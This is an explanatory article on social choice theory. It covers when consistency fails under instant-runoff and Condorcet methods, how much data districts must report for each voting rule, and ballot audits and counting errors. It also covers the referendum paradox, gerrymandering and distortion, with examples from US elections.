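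In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab, and Cam Gordon came third. Yet Arab wins both parts when the ward is split into a group of four precincts at its northern and southern ends and a group of the other seven. This is true with all five original candidates and with only the last three. Under another division, with five precincts on one side, Arab wins both parts only when the field is reduced to three, so removing candidates can create a paradox that doesn't occur with the full field.

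The only election with a split along district lines was the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. Mary Peltola won, Sarah Palin came second and Nick Begich came third. Alaska has 40 state House districts, and overseas ballots are recorded as a 41st. The table shows one way to group these into two parts so that Begich wins both.

| | All voters | 12 districts and overseas ballots | Other 28 districts |
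|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 12,437 | 63,362 |
| Palin | 58,974 | 17,647 | 41,327 |
| Begich | 53,810 | 12,453 | 41,357 |
| Final round | Peltola beats Palin, 91,277 to 86,044 | Begich beats Palin, 20,348 to 18,477 | Begich beats Peltola, 65,929 to 65,905 |

Begich wins both parts of this split only because several narrow margins go his way. Peltola is eliminated by 16 votes in the first part, Palin is eliminated by 30 in the second, and Begich wins the final there by 24. McCune and Wilson report hundreds of groupings in which Begich wins both parts, but there are more than a trillion ways to divide 41 units in two. They found none in which both parts were connected regions, mainly because the district in the state's south-eastern corner usually had to join districts far away.

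No grouping lets Palin win both parts. McCune and Wilson think the likely reason is that Begich was the Condorcet winner, while Palin would have lost to either rival one-to-one. Begich beats each rival one-to-one in both columns of the table, so a Condorcet method would have elected him in each part and in the whole. The paradox adds little here to the complaint his supporters already had. The only other American election in the data that failed to elect its Condorcet winner was the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. Either of the two losers there could win both parts of some split, but the records don't show precincts.

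### Condorcet methods

Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou (2012), in *Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?*, studied how often Condorcet methods violate this axiom when two groups merge. Exact probabilities are hard to calculate even with three candidates. Each group has six ballot shares that add up to 1, so five can vary freely, and the probability for a pair of groups is a volume in ten dimensions.

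The 0.37% that Brandt and colleagues cite for minimax is a share of only the pairs that have a winner in common, so it is not directly comparable with Plassmann and Tideman's 0.02% for IRV.

Plassmann and Tideman's spatial model limits how often a candidate who wins both groups can lose the combined vote under any Condorcet method. In large electorates, about 0.085% of the model's elections have majority cycles. Such a loss requires at least one group to have no Condorcet winner, so it can happen in at most about 0.17% of pairs of groups. The true rate must be lower, since most cycles would not lead to a reversal, but the limit is too loose to show whether Condorcet methods or IRV fail less often. Of the 14 methods they compared, Plassmann and Tideman preferred Black's and Nanson's, although both are inconsistent and the Borda count is not.

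McCune and Wilson leave the search for splits under Condorcet methods to future work. But when voters lie on a line, the whole electorate and every part of it have a Condorcet winner, apart from ties, so no split can produce the paradox under a Condorcet method. Under IRV, 16.6% of these elections were susceptible.

Real voters' preferences don't fit neatly on a line, and real ballots can be split against a Condorcet winner. In Minneapolis Ward 7, for example, suppose one part contains 185 ballots ranking Cashman > Graham > Foxworth, 186 ranking Graham > Foxworth > Cashman, and 185 ranking Foxworth > Cashman > Graham. In that part, Cashman beats Graham by 184 votes, Graham beats Foxworth by 186, and Foxworth beats Cashman by 186.

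In the first part, Graham has the smallest defeat and so wins under minimax, and also wins under ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule. Among the remaining 7,413 ballots, Graham beats Cashman by 8 and Foxworth by 3,557, and so is the Condorcet winner. Graham wins both parts, but Cashman is the Condorcet winner of the whole ward.

Cashman led Graham by 176 votes overall, and the cycle in the first part had to be strong enough to offset that lead. Only 185 voters in the ward ranked Foxworth first, Cashman second and Graham third, and the split uses all of them. If Cashman had led Graham by 300 votes, no division of the ballots would have let Graham win both parts under minimax.

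## What each district must report for the winner to be computed

Natural boundaries rarely divide an electorate in a way that changes an IRV winner, but officials count every large election by district, so each district must send counts to the central office. With ten candidates, a plurality election needs ten numbers from each district. IRV needs thousands, unless the central office can ask the districts for new counts after each round.

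### Piles of ballots that no later ballots can tell apart

In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate* (2009), Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues worked out how short a district's report can be. Two piles with the same number of ballots are equivalent under a voting method if adding the same further ballots to each always gives the same winner. A district only has to report which class of equivalent piles its own ballots belong to. If there are g classes, this takes log₂ g bits, rounded up, which is called the method's compilation complexity. It depends on the number of candidates, p, and the number of ballots in the pile, m.

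Under plurality, two piles are equivalent exactly when every candidate has the same number of first preferences in both. Equal totals are sufficient because the final count is a sum. They are also necessary. North's 12 ballots from the 21-voter example give A 5 votes, B 3 and C 4. Suppose another pile gives each candidate 4 votes, and the remaining districts add 8 votes for A and 9 for B. A then wins 13 to 12 with North's ballots, but B wins 13 to 12 with the other pile. If both piles produced the same report, the central office would get one of these elections wrong.

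The same argument works for any two piles of the same size with different totals. If A has more votes in the first pile than in the second, some rival B must have more in the second than in the first. Enough late ballots for A and B can put both ahead of everyone else with either pile, and can be split so that A leads B by one vote with the first. Switching to the second pile takes at least one vote from A and gives at least one to B, so B wins.

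There are 91 ways to divide 12 votes among three candidates, so a district with 12 voters needs 7 bits to report its plurality totals. The name of the district winner would take only 2 bits, but it isn't enough to compute the overall winner. Reporting how many voters submitted each of the six rankings would take 13 bits.

### Points, pairs and runoffs

Borda reports contain points instead of votes. They take on the order of p log(mp) bits, because no candidate can have more than m(p − 1) points. The last candidate's points can be calculated from the others', since every ballot adds the same total number of points.

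For a Condorcet method, each district must report every entry of its pairwise matrix. In North, 5 of the 12 voters prefer A to B. Suppose another group of 12 splits 6 to 6, and 13 more voters rank A and B in the top two places, seven with A first and six with B first. If the 13 join North, B beats A by 13 to 12. If they join the other group instead, A beats B by 13 to 12. The 13 are a majority of the 25 voters in either case, so A and B both beat every other candidate, and the winner between them is the Condorcet winner. Even Copeland's method, which uses only who won each comparison, therefore needs the vote counts from each district.

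For Condorcet methods that use only the pairwise matrix, a district with p candidates and m ballots must report on the order of p² log m bits. In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2010), Xia and Conitzer found a small mistake in the 2009 proof that no shorter report is possible. They proved a lower bound of the same order for cases where ballots clearly outnumber candidates.

For a two-candidate runoff, each district must report first preferences, which decide the finalists, and the pairwise matrix, which decides the final. These reports are longer than Borda's, although voters have less to do in a runoff, since they only have to name one candidate and then choose between two.

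Reports can be shorter if officials know how many ballots are still to come. Xia and Conitzer give a plurality example in which A has 10 votes, B has 3, and four ballots are outstanding. B can't win, and still couldn't if it had 5 votes now, so officials can record A's lead as 5 instead of 7. When no ballots are outstanding, officials need to record only the winner's name.

### A table for every set of eliminated candidates

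Each round of IRV is a plurality count, so the districts' counts can be added once everyone knows which candidates remain. Districts don't know this in advance, but each one can prepare a count for every set of candidates that might have been eliminated. These are the tables for the 21 voters.

| Already eliminated | North | South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A 5, B 3, C 4 | A 3, B 4, C 2 | A 8, B 7, C 6 |
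| A | B 8, C 4 | B 7, C 2 | B 15, C 6 |
| B | A 8, C 4 | A 7, C 2 | A 15, C 6 |
| C | A 5, B 7 | A 5, B 4 | A 10, B 11 |

Officials add the two tables and see from the first row that C is last. They then go to the row for C, where B wins 11 to 10.

Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that an IRV report can't leave out any of this information. Suppose two piles differ in one row, with A having more votes there in one pile and B having more in the other. Late ballots can eliminate exactly the candidates listed in that row first, leave A and B one vote apart for last place, and make whichever of them survives the winner. The winner then depends on which pile the district had.

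With three candidates and complete ballots, you can work out from the table how many voters chose each ranking. For example, the number who rank A > B > C is the number who prefer B to C minus the number who put B first. In North, that is 8 − 3 = 5.

With ten candidates, any of 512 sets of rivals could be eliminated before a given candidate, so the table has 10 × 512 = 5,120 entries. That is far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible complete rankings, or the 9,864,100 possible rankings if voters may rank only some of the candidates.

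The proof shows what the report must contain, but not its exact length in bits. The 2009 paper gives a lower limit by considering only one candidate's entries, which sort the m ballots into 2ᵖ⁻¹ groups by which rivals rank above that candidate. The upper limit is p times the lower limit. Xia and Conitzer left IRV to future work.

For large piles of complete ballots, the size of the report is close to the upper limit. Each row of the table adds up to m, so one entry in each row is redundant. With ten candidates, the table has 1,023 rows, and removing one entry from each leaves 4,097 entries that no other equation links. As m grows, the report therefore approaches 4,097 × log₂ m bits, compared with a lower limit of about 511 × log₂ m and an upper limit of about 5,110 × log₂ m.

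Here are the sizes for a district with ten candidates and 1,000 complete ballots.

| Method | What the district sends | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first preferences | 10 | 72 |
| Borda | points | 10 | at most 119 |
| Condorcet methods based on the matrix | pairwise matrix | 90 | at most 449 |
| Two-candidate runoff | first preferences and matrix | 100 | at most 520 |
| IRV | table for every set of eliminated candidates | 5,120 | between 1,390 and 13,262 |
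| Any method that treats voters alike | number of voters with each ranking | 3,628,800 | 13,262 |

The last row is also the upper limit for IRV here, because with so few ballots most rankings don't occur and a list of the ballots is shorter than the table.

IRV is not summable under Electowiki's definition, which calls a method "kth-order summable" if its reports never need more than a constant times pᵏ log V bits, where V is the number of voters. Plurality is first-order summable and the pairwise matrix is second-order. The 5,120-entry table is too big to qualify, and the lower limit rules out any smaller summary that would, because that limit roughly doubles with each extra candidate when there are plenty of ballots.

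Advocates sometimes overstate how much each district must report. Bristow-Johnson, who campaigns for Condorcet counting, says each polling place would have to publish 1,236 tallies for IRV with six candidates, one for each way of filling in a ballot (after merging rankings that differ only in whether they name the last candidate). The table of eliminations needs only 186, leaving out entries where only one candidate remains. A Condorcet count would still need only 30.

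All of these reports are small for a computer, since even 13,262 bits is less than two kilobytes. Chevaleyre and colleagues considered this objection in an earlier version of their paper and replied that people also need to be able to check the result. Voters can watch a count in a small district and compare it with ten published totals, but they can't realistically do that with thousands of entries.

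### Reports for committees

Karia and Lang's *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate for Multi-Winner Voting Rules* (2024) extends these results to elections with several seats. Suppose there are ten candidates and three seats.

- If a committee's score is the sum of its members' individual scores, as when the candidates with the most Borda points win, ten totals are enough.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which counts each voter's favourite committee member, needs a total for each of the 120 possible committees.
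- Methods that elect a committee whose members all beat or tie every outsider, whenever one exists, need the pairwise matrix.

For Chamberlin–Courant, Karia and Lang could not determine the exact number of bits because the committees' totals constrain each other. They also left open the same question for the single transferable vote, the multi-winner version of IRV.

When the candidates with the most approvals win, each district only needs to report the differences between candidates' approval totals, not the totals themselves. Karia and Lang give an example with two seats. In a town of five voters, B and C each have one more approval than A, who has one more than D. In a town of three voters, A has one more approval than B and D, who each have two more than C. Adding these differences puts A and B level, two approvals ahead of C and D, so A and B are elected.

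Sequential plurality gives a seat to the candidate with the most first preferences, deletes that candidate from the ballots, and repeats. For three seats and ten candidates, a district can report a table like the one for IRV, with at most two candidates removed, which has 460 entries. Karia and Lang state a theorem that requires more than this, namely the number of voters with each ordered top three, which makes 720 counts. The ballots A > B > C > D and B > A > D > C have different top threes from the ballots A > B > D > C and B > A > C > D. But whichever candidates already have seats, both pairs give every remaining candidate the same number of votes, so adding the same ballots to either pair gives the same winners.

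### What precincts can publish on election night

Under IRV, as under plurality, a precinct can publish its first-preference totals as soon as it has counted them. If the combined totals give one candidate a majority, that candidate has won. Maine and New York City declare the winner at that point, according to *Tabulation Options for RCV Tabulation*, the documentation for RCTab, a program that counts ranked ballots.

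When district totals aren't enough to find the winner, officials usually collect the ballots or their cast vote records centrally. A cast vote record is the voting system's record of the marks on one ballot. RCTab requires the full set of ballots or records because a total of second preferences doesn't show which candidates' ballots they came from.

Officials could also count IRV ballots round by round. Each precinct sends ten first-preference totals, the central office announces who is eliminated, the precincts send nine new totals, and so on. Each precinct sends at most 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 numbers, fewer than the 90 in a pairwise matrix, though Electowiki counts this against IRV as extra data. The main drawback is delay, because every precinct must finish a round before any can start the next. If late ballots change an elimination, the precincts have to go back to that round.

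Asking again after each round also saves effort for voters in online polls. The last-placed of ten candidates has at most a tenth of the ballots, so at most a tenth of the voters must name a new choice, then at most a ninth in the next round, and so on. Voters name fewer than 2.5 candidates each on average, instead of ranking all ten. de Panafieu and colleagues proved in 2026 that no procedure for IRV can improve on this method by more than a constant factor in the worst case. IRV therefore needs much less communication when voters are asked in rounds than when the winner is computed from a single report.

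Partial IRV results can make an elimination certain if the last-placed candidate trails everyone else by more votes than there are ballots outstanding. RCTab's documentation gives an example with 200 votes, in which A has 80, B has 70 and four others have 50 between them. All four can be eliminated at once because their combined votes are fewer than B's. Each precinct would then need to send only its count of A against B.

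*Identifying Possible Winners in Ranked Choice Voting Elections with Outstanding Ballots* (2022) describes an algorithm that finds which elimination orders remain possible. It mentions San Francisco's 2018 mayoral election, which took a week to settle, largely because of late postal ballots. A close plurality election would also have to wait for late ballots.

### Checking a central count

Many critics of IRV see central counting as its main practical weakness. STAR Voting, an advocacy group for a rival method, argues that local subtotals help officials check for errors as they count. Bristow-Johnson objects that IRV moves ballot data "opaquely" from polling places to a central office. With a summable method, observers at each polling place can note the local totals, and anyone can add the published numbers. To change the result, an official would have to change a number that witnesses had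 already seen.

A defender of IRV can answer that officials should publish the cast vote records so that anyone can repeat the count. According to RCTab's documentation, automated systems can run the extra rounds in seconds once the records are available. The records also let people check things that totals don't show, such as how the software treated blank or duplicate rankings.

Alaska's Division of Elections publishes both cast vote records and round-by-round reports, so others can check its counts. *Counting by the Book* (Horowitz, 2026) recounted 115 contests held since 2022, using a program with a machine-checked proof that it follows a stated interpretation of the state's rules. The recount produced the same winner in every contest but counted 75 ballots in 10 contests differently from the official results.

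One of these voters marked Nick Begich as first, second and third choice and Sarah Palin as fourth. Alaska's rules require officials to disregard repeated rankings and to stop counting a ballot after two blank rankings in a row. If officials treat the repeated marks as blanks, the ballot stops counting when Begich is eliminated; otherwise it passes to Palin. The official results match the first reading, but Horowitz interprets the law the second way.

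Such rules can make even the 5,120-entry table insufficient. Another Alaskan ballot ranks Begich first, both Chris Bye and a write-in second, and Palin third. Under Horowitz's reading, the ballot becomes permanently inactive if Begich is eliminated while Bye is still in the race. If Bye is eliminated first, the ballot passes to Palin when Begich is eliminated. Palin's total after both eliminations therefore depends on their order.

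Published ballots have drawbacks too. Karia and Lang note that they could reveal too much about voters. When millions of rankings are possible, a vote buyer could demand an unusual one and look for it in the records. Checking the records also requires software, and recounting them can't show whether they match the paper ballots.

Risk-limiting audits deal with that last problem by checking randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or officials have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported winner is wrong, the chance that the audit misses the error is below a limit set in advance. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that audits comparing individual ballots with their records need a complete table of cast vote records. These audits need the table even in plurality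 elections, so summability does not remove the need for ballot-level records.

IRV audits exist, although they are newer. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (2024) describes two methods, RAIRE and AWAIRE. Both test simple statements that together rule out every elimination order with a different winner. For the 21 voters, three statements would be enough: B has more first preferences than C, B beats A one-to-one, and B beats C one-to-one. B then can't be eliminated first and wins against either remaining candidate, so auditors don't need to establish whether A or C was eliminated first. RAIRE uses cast vote records to choose the statements, but AWAIRE can work without them. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023) develops audits for Condorcet methods.

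### Two counting errors

STAR Voting cites two mistakes as evidence for summability, one in New York City in 2021 and one in Alameda County, California, in 2022.

On 29 June 2021, a week after election day, New York's Board of Elections published the first ranked count of the Democratic mayoral primary. The count included about 135,000 test ballots. The board said nobody had deleted them from its election software, according to CBS News. The campaign of Eric Adams, the eventual winner, noticed the discrepancy immediately, according to the Better Government Association.

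Reinvent Albany's *Watchdog Statement on NYC BOE Blunder* (2021) defended ranked-choice voting and blamed a "chronically dysfunctional" board. The NYC Public Advocate's *Public Advocate's Statement On The NYC Board Of Elections Reporting Issues* (2021) also blamed the board, not the voting method.

They are right about the cause, because test data left in a database can spoil any count that uses it. But IRV created the opportunity for the mistake. With a summable method, the board could have added up the election-night tallies without a separate run through the ballot images. Summability also made the mistake easy to spot, because extra ballots inflate the first-round total, which is the one part of an IRV count that outsiders can compare with a sum of precinct results.

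The Alameda error was more serious because officials certified the wrong winner, Nick Resnick instead of Mike Hutchinson, in the November 2022 school board election in Oakland's District 4. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally* explains that the counting system had the wrong setting for ballots with a blank ranking. If a voter left the first choice blank, the second choice should have moved up immediately. Election Law Blog reports that the system instead suspended these ballots for the first round and brought them back only after a candidate had been eliminated. San Francisco used the same equipment with the correct setting.

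The setting affected 235 of about 26,000 ballots, according to the League of Women Voters of Oakland's *Update on Registrar of Voters Review of OUSD District 4 Suspended Ballots* (2023). With three candidates, the suspended ballots were back in the count by the final round, so they could have changed the winner only by changing who was eliminated first. According to a registrar's press release reproduced by Ballotpedia (2023), no other ranked-choice result in the county changed.

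The lack of summability did not cause this error. If every precinct had used the same setting, each would have produced a wrong table, and the tables would have added up to the wrong winner. A Borda count could also lose votes through a bad rule for blanks. Elimination made the 235 ballots so important, because it let a small gap in the first round decide who reached the final.

Precinct totals would not have exposed the mistake either. The California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition and FairVote, which both campaign for ranked-choice voting, found it after the county had certified the result. According to the League, the corrected result relied on public data showing the rankings on each of these ballots. The Alameda County Grand Jury (2025) praised the registrar's work but called for more transparency in the county's elections.

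## When districts report only their winners

With only two candidates, officials can find the majority winner from just two vote totals per district. Many elections use two tiers instead. Each district reports only its winner, and the candidate or party that wins the most districts wins the election. US presidential elections work in nearly the same way, except that the states have different weights.

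Majority rule between two candidates is consistent and summable, but the overall result can still be wrong if districts report only their winners. The example below has three districts of 100 voters each.

| | A | B | Reported winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 51 | 49 | A |
| District 2 | 51 | 49 | A |
| District 3 | 10 | 90 | B |
| All voters | 112 | 188 | A, by two districts to one |

### Why the winners are not enough

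No other way of combining the reports would solve this. The reports A, A, B also fit an election in which A wins the first two districts by 90 to 10 and B wins the third by 51 to 49. A then wins overall by 229 votes to 71. Any rule that uses only the reports must elect the same candidate in both elections, so it gets one of them wrong. Knowing the size of each district doesn't help, since every district has 100 voters in both elections.

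Consistency guarantees an overall win only to a candidate who wins every district. A candidate who loses the popular vote can therefore win most districts, but not all of them.

Winning most of them can take surprisingly few votes. With 101 districts of 101 voters, a candidate needs 51 votes in each of 51 districts, which is 2,601 votes out of 10,201, or about 25.5%. (With three or more candidates, the plurality winner may carry no district at all, and so may not appear in any report.)

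Here the districts disagree, and the full count has an uncontroversial winner, whom officials could find by adding two numbers from each district. The reinforcement paradox is a different problem because it arises even when officials have every ballot.

Social choice theorists call this reversal the referendum paradox. It is also called "election inversion" or the "compound majority paradox". *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* (Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a conflict between the decision of representatives elected in separate jurisdictions and the decision the voters would have made in a referendum.

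### The US elections of 2000 and 2016

In 48 of the 50 US states, the candidate with the most votes takes all of the state's electors. These are the official totals for two presidential elections in which the winner had fewer votes nationwide than the runner-up.

| | 2000 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's votes | George W. Bush, 50,456,002 (47.9%) | Donald Trump, 62,984,828 (46.1%) |
| Runner-up's votes | Al Gore, 50,999,897 (48.4%) | Hillary Clinton, 65,853,514 (48.2%) |
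| Runner-up's lead in votes | 543,895 | 2,868,686 |
| Electoral votes cast | Bush 271, Gore 266 | Trump 304, Clinton 227 |

In 2000, Bush won Florida and its 25 electors by 537 votes. In 2016, Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes, and their 46 electors decided the election. Clinton won California by almost 4.3 million votes, but a one-vote lead would have earned her the same electors.

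Small states also have extra weight, because every state gets two electors in addition to those based on its population. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) calculate in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* that Gore would have won in 2000 by 225 to 211 without these extra electors. By the same calculation, Trump would still have won in 2016, by 246 to 190, so that reversal did not depend on the extra electors.

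The totals do not prove that Gore or Clinton would have won a national popular vote. Neither had a majority, and the candidates campaigned for electors, not for votes in safe states. In a different contest, some people would have voted differently, and some who stayed home would have voted.

Reversals also occur in other countries. In the British election of 1951, Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but only 295 seats to their 321. Feix and colleagues also describe the 2001 local elections around Caen in France, where the left won 54% of the votes but only 26 of the 70 seats on the area's joint council. The right had carried Caen by 20,065 votes to 14,575 and taken all of the city's 26 seats. However, the right received no votes in eight of the 18 towns, presumably because it didn't stand there, and it was ahead in the other ten, so this case is weaker than it looks.

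### How likely is a reversal?

Feix and colleagues estimated the probability for two candidates and states of equal size, using the impartial culture and IAC models. Under impartial culture, each voter chooses as if by tossing a fair coin. Under IAC, a candidate's share of the vote in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of the other states.

For three large states, the IAC probability that the candidate who wins most states loses the popular vote is exactly one in eight. If A's lead in each state is A's share of the vote minus one half, the three leads are the coordinates of a random point in a cube with sides of length 1. The points where A wins states 1 and 2 but loses the popular vote form a pyramid with volume 1/48. There are six such pyramids, because any of the three states can be the odd one out and either candidate can win the popular vote. Together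 they fill 6/48, or one eighth, of the cube.

| Number of states | Impartial culture | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Very many (odd number) | about 20.5% | about 16.5% |

Adding states does not eliminate the risk. With many states, the number of states that A carries and A's total vote behave like two correlated normal variables, and adding states does not change their correlation, which is about 0.80 under impartial culture and 0.87 under IAC. The chance that the two give different winners is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This gives 20.6% and 16.7%, in agreement with the simulations. Mark Wilson and Geoffrey Pritchard had questioned the published limit in 2007. *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet, 2011) explained the disagreement and gave further methods of calculating the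 limit.

Both models describe elections in which neither candidate is the favourite. Feix and colleagues therefore added a model in which one candidate has a national advantage and the states' vote shares are spread evenly around the national figure. With 51 states and a spread of 10 percentage points each way, the chance of a reversal is about 7% if the favourite expects 52% nationally and about 1.5% at 53%, so a clear national lead makes a reversal unlikely. Of the ten closest US presidential elections up to 2000, three were reversals (1876, 1888 and 2000), and the models with no favourite predict about two.

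The answer also depends heavily on how the model links the states. *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* applies IAC to the whole electorate, so every national result from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Close national results are therefore rare, which makes an inversion unlikely. Its probability shrinks as districts grow and is about 0.1309/√n for n voters per district, or 0.13% with 10,000 voters in each.

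Different weights for the districts can reduce the risk but not remove it. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed weights proportional to the square root of each district's population, which give all voters the same chance of casting the decisive vote if they vote independently. Lepelley, Merlin and their co-authors showed in 2014 that these weights do not always minimise the probability of a reversal, even with three districts. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) instead chooses weights that minimise the "democracy deficit", a measure of how far the council's vote differs from the popular margin. If districts vote independently, a district's best weight is proportional to its average margin of victory. That margin grows with the square root of the population if voters within the district also vote independently, but with the population itself if they tend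 to vote alike.

### Rules that no map can change

Under majority rule, redrawing the districts can change the winner even if nobody changes their vote. *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies* (Bervoets and Merlin, 2010) gives an example with five voters, three for A and two for B. If A's supporters share one district and B's supporters have a district each, B wins two districts to one. If one A supporter and one B supporter swap districts, A wins two to one.

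Chambers, in *Consistent representative democracy* (2008), looked for rules that avoid this. His condition, representative consistency, requires that counting all the votes directly gives the same result as counting only the district winners, each weighted by the district's population. This is much stronger than consistency because it also applies when the districts disagree.

Chambers found that when districts report only their winners, very few voting rules give the same result however the districts are drawn. If such a rule also treats all voters alike and elects any unanimous choice, each voter can veto certain candidates. For example, suppose a town votes on a northern road, a southern road or no road, and it builds a road only if everyone chooses the same one. Any disagreement within or between districts means no road, so the district boundaries don't affect the result. But a single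 voter can block a road that everyone else wants.

Bervoets and Merlin reached a similar conclusion without requiring districts to use the same rule or weighting them by population. Their argument is short with two candidates and three districts. Suppose two people vote for A and two for B, and a district always elects its unanimous choice.

1. If A's supporters share a district and B's supporters have a district each, the districts report A, B, B.
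2. If B's supporters share a district and A's supporters have a district each, the districts report A, A, B.
3. The ballots are the same, so a rule that no map can change must elect the same candidate from both reports. The order of the districts cannot matter either, because the voters could swap districts.
4. Every mixed report therefore elects the same candidate, say B. A single B supporter, alone in a district, is enough to make the report mixed, however many people vote for A.

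So A can never win if even one vote goes against A. The other possibilities are no better, and they include a rule that elects the same candidate whatever the votes are.

If the requirement that a district elect its unanimous choice applies only to one-voter districts, one more kind of rule becomes possible. A district elects A if A has an odd number of votes there, and the country elects A if an odd number of districts did. This works because A's national total is odd exactly when an odd number of districts have odd totals for A, so the district winners are all the rule needs. It would be an absurd way to choose a government, since any voter who switched sides would change the result.

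Steps 1 and 2 rely on districts of different sizes, which Bervoets and Merlin acknowledge as a limitation. Their result for two candidates also holds when every district has exactly two voters, but they leave open whether it holds for larger districts of equal size. Under majority rule, the winner can depend on how voters are divided even when districts are the same size. For example, four A supporters and five B supporters can be divided into districts of three as AAB, AAB and BBB, so A wins, or as AAA, ABB and BBB, so B wins.

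Districts could report more than a winner's name without reporting totals. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, lets each district send a complete ranking, which then counts once for each of its voters. With four or more candidates, no such rule satisfies representative consistency, treats voters alike and candidates alike, and respects unanimous preferences. (Mori's theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible voters.)

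Under the Borda count, replacing a district's ballots with its overall ranking can change the result. Suppose one voter puts X first and ranks everyone else equal, a second is indifferent between all the candidates, and a third puts Y first and ranks everyone else equal. X and Y tie in a direct count. If the first two voters form a district, its ranking puts X first and counts twice, so X beats Y even though only one of the district's two voters preferred X.

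Reporting only district outcomes can work if the outcome is a number instead of a candidate. In *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, Chambers considers voters who choose points between 0 and 1 and characterises a family of rules based on averages. If each district reports its average, weighting the averages by population gives the national average, however the districts are drawn. But multiplying a district's average by its population gives its total, so these districts are in effect still reporting their totals.

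### Drawing the map on purpose

Politicians can exploit the gap between votes and district wins by drawing the district boundaries themselves. This is called gerrymandering. The word dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts approved a district shaped like a salamander. Here are three maps for the 300 voters at the start of this section.

| Map | District 1, A to B | District 2, A to B | District 3, A to B | Districts won |
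|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51–49 | 51–49 | 10–90 | A 2, B 1 |
| Supporters spread evenly | 37–63 | 37–63 | 38–62 | B 3 |
| Supporters kept together | 100–0 | 12–88 | 0–100 | A 1, B 2 |

The original map helps A by packing 90 of B's supporters into District 3, 39 more than B needs to win there, and spreading the rest so that B narrowly loses the other two districts. No map could give A all three districts, because a candidate who wins every district also wins the popular vote, and A lost it.

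In 2016, Republicans in North Carolina won 53.3% of the statewide vote for the US House and 10 of the 13 seats. In a 2019 case about that map, the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026), in *Representation in District-Based Elections*, therefore consider changing how votes become seats. In their model, two parties compete for a state's seats, and the rule balances matching each district's majority against matching the parties' statewide vote shares. As the statewide shares gain weight, the party with too few seats receives extra ones, starting with the districts it lost most narrowly. The possible rules range from electing every district's local winner to proportional representation, which would have given North Carolina's Republicans seven seats.

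Proportional representation is the only rule in the family under which neither party can gain seats from a new map. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the rule uses vote totals. Its drawback is that some districts get a representative from the party that lost there.

Aybas and colleagues also examined US House elections from 2002 to 2024. Maps drawn by legislatures controlled by one party generally departed further from proportionality than maps drawn by courts or nonpartisan authorities. Republican legislatures' maps look worse than Democratic ones by a much larger margin under the efficiency gap, a common measure of gerrymandering, than under the other two measures. The efficiency gap allows extra seats for the party that wins statewide, so part of the difference depends on what counts as a fair result.

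Another idea is to have both parties assign voters to districts in a competitive game. Bierbrauer and Polborn (2020), in *Competitive Gerrymandering and the Popular Vote*, design one in which each party has a simple strategy that guarantees it a majority of districts whenever it wins the popular vote.

Computer scientists study a simplified version of gerrymandering called control by partitioning voters. An organiser splits the voters into two groups, each group holds a first round, and the whole electorate then chooses between the winners. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2016) shows how easy this kind of control can be under antiplurality, in which the candidate with the fewest last places wins.

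Suppose that 97 of 100 voters rank C last, two rank A last and one ranks B last, and that a group whose vote is tied sends no candidate to the final. The organiser puts the 97 in one group, where A and B tie and both are eliminated. Nobody in the other group ranks C last, so C wins there and is the only finalist.

With two candidates and majority rule, the organiser can't change the result. The majority's choice must lead in at least one group, so it reaches the final, which counts everyone's votes. Real gerrymandering works with two parties because there is no such final.

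### How much voters can lose

Counting reversals does not show how bad they are. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) measures this by assuming that each voter's values for the candidates add up to 1. A candidate's welfare is the sum of all voters' values for that candidate. Distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best candidate's welfare to the winner's.

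In this example, three districts of 100 voters each use score voting to choose among four candidates, and voters report their true values.

| District | Each voter's values | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 0.25 for A, just under 0.25 for B, C and D | A |
| 2 | 1 for B | B |
| 3 | just over 0.5 for C, just under 0.5 for B | C |

A and B each win one district, so a tie-break decides, and it may choose A, whose welfare is about 25. B's welfare is about 175, seven times as high, and B would have won if officials had added the scores. Voters in District 1 hardly care who wins, but their district's report counts as much as the one from District 2, where everyone wants only B.

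With m candidates and k equal districts, the distortion of score voting is exactly 1 + mk/2, compared with 1 when there is a single count. No method of choosing the district winners has a better worst case. The distortion of plurality is 1 + 3m²k/4, or 37 in an election of this size, because a vote for one candidate also leaves out how strongly the voter prefers that candidate.

These are worst cases, and typical losses are much smaller. The harm depends mostly on how the districts are drawn. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ran simulations using ratings of eight jokes by 100 people at a time. Dividing the people into districts at random raised the average distortion of plurality by 3.7% with five districts and by 6.4% with 25. When the researchers tried 100 random maps for each group and kept the worst, the average rose from about 1 to about 5.

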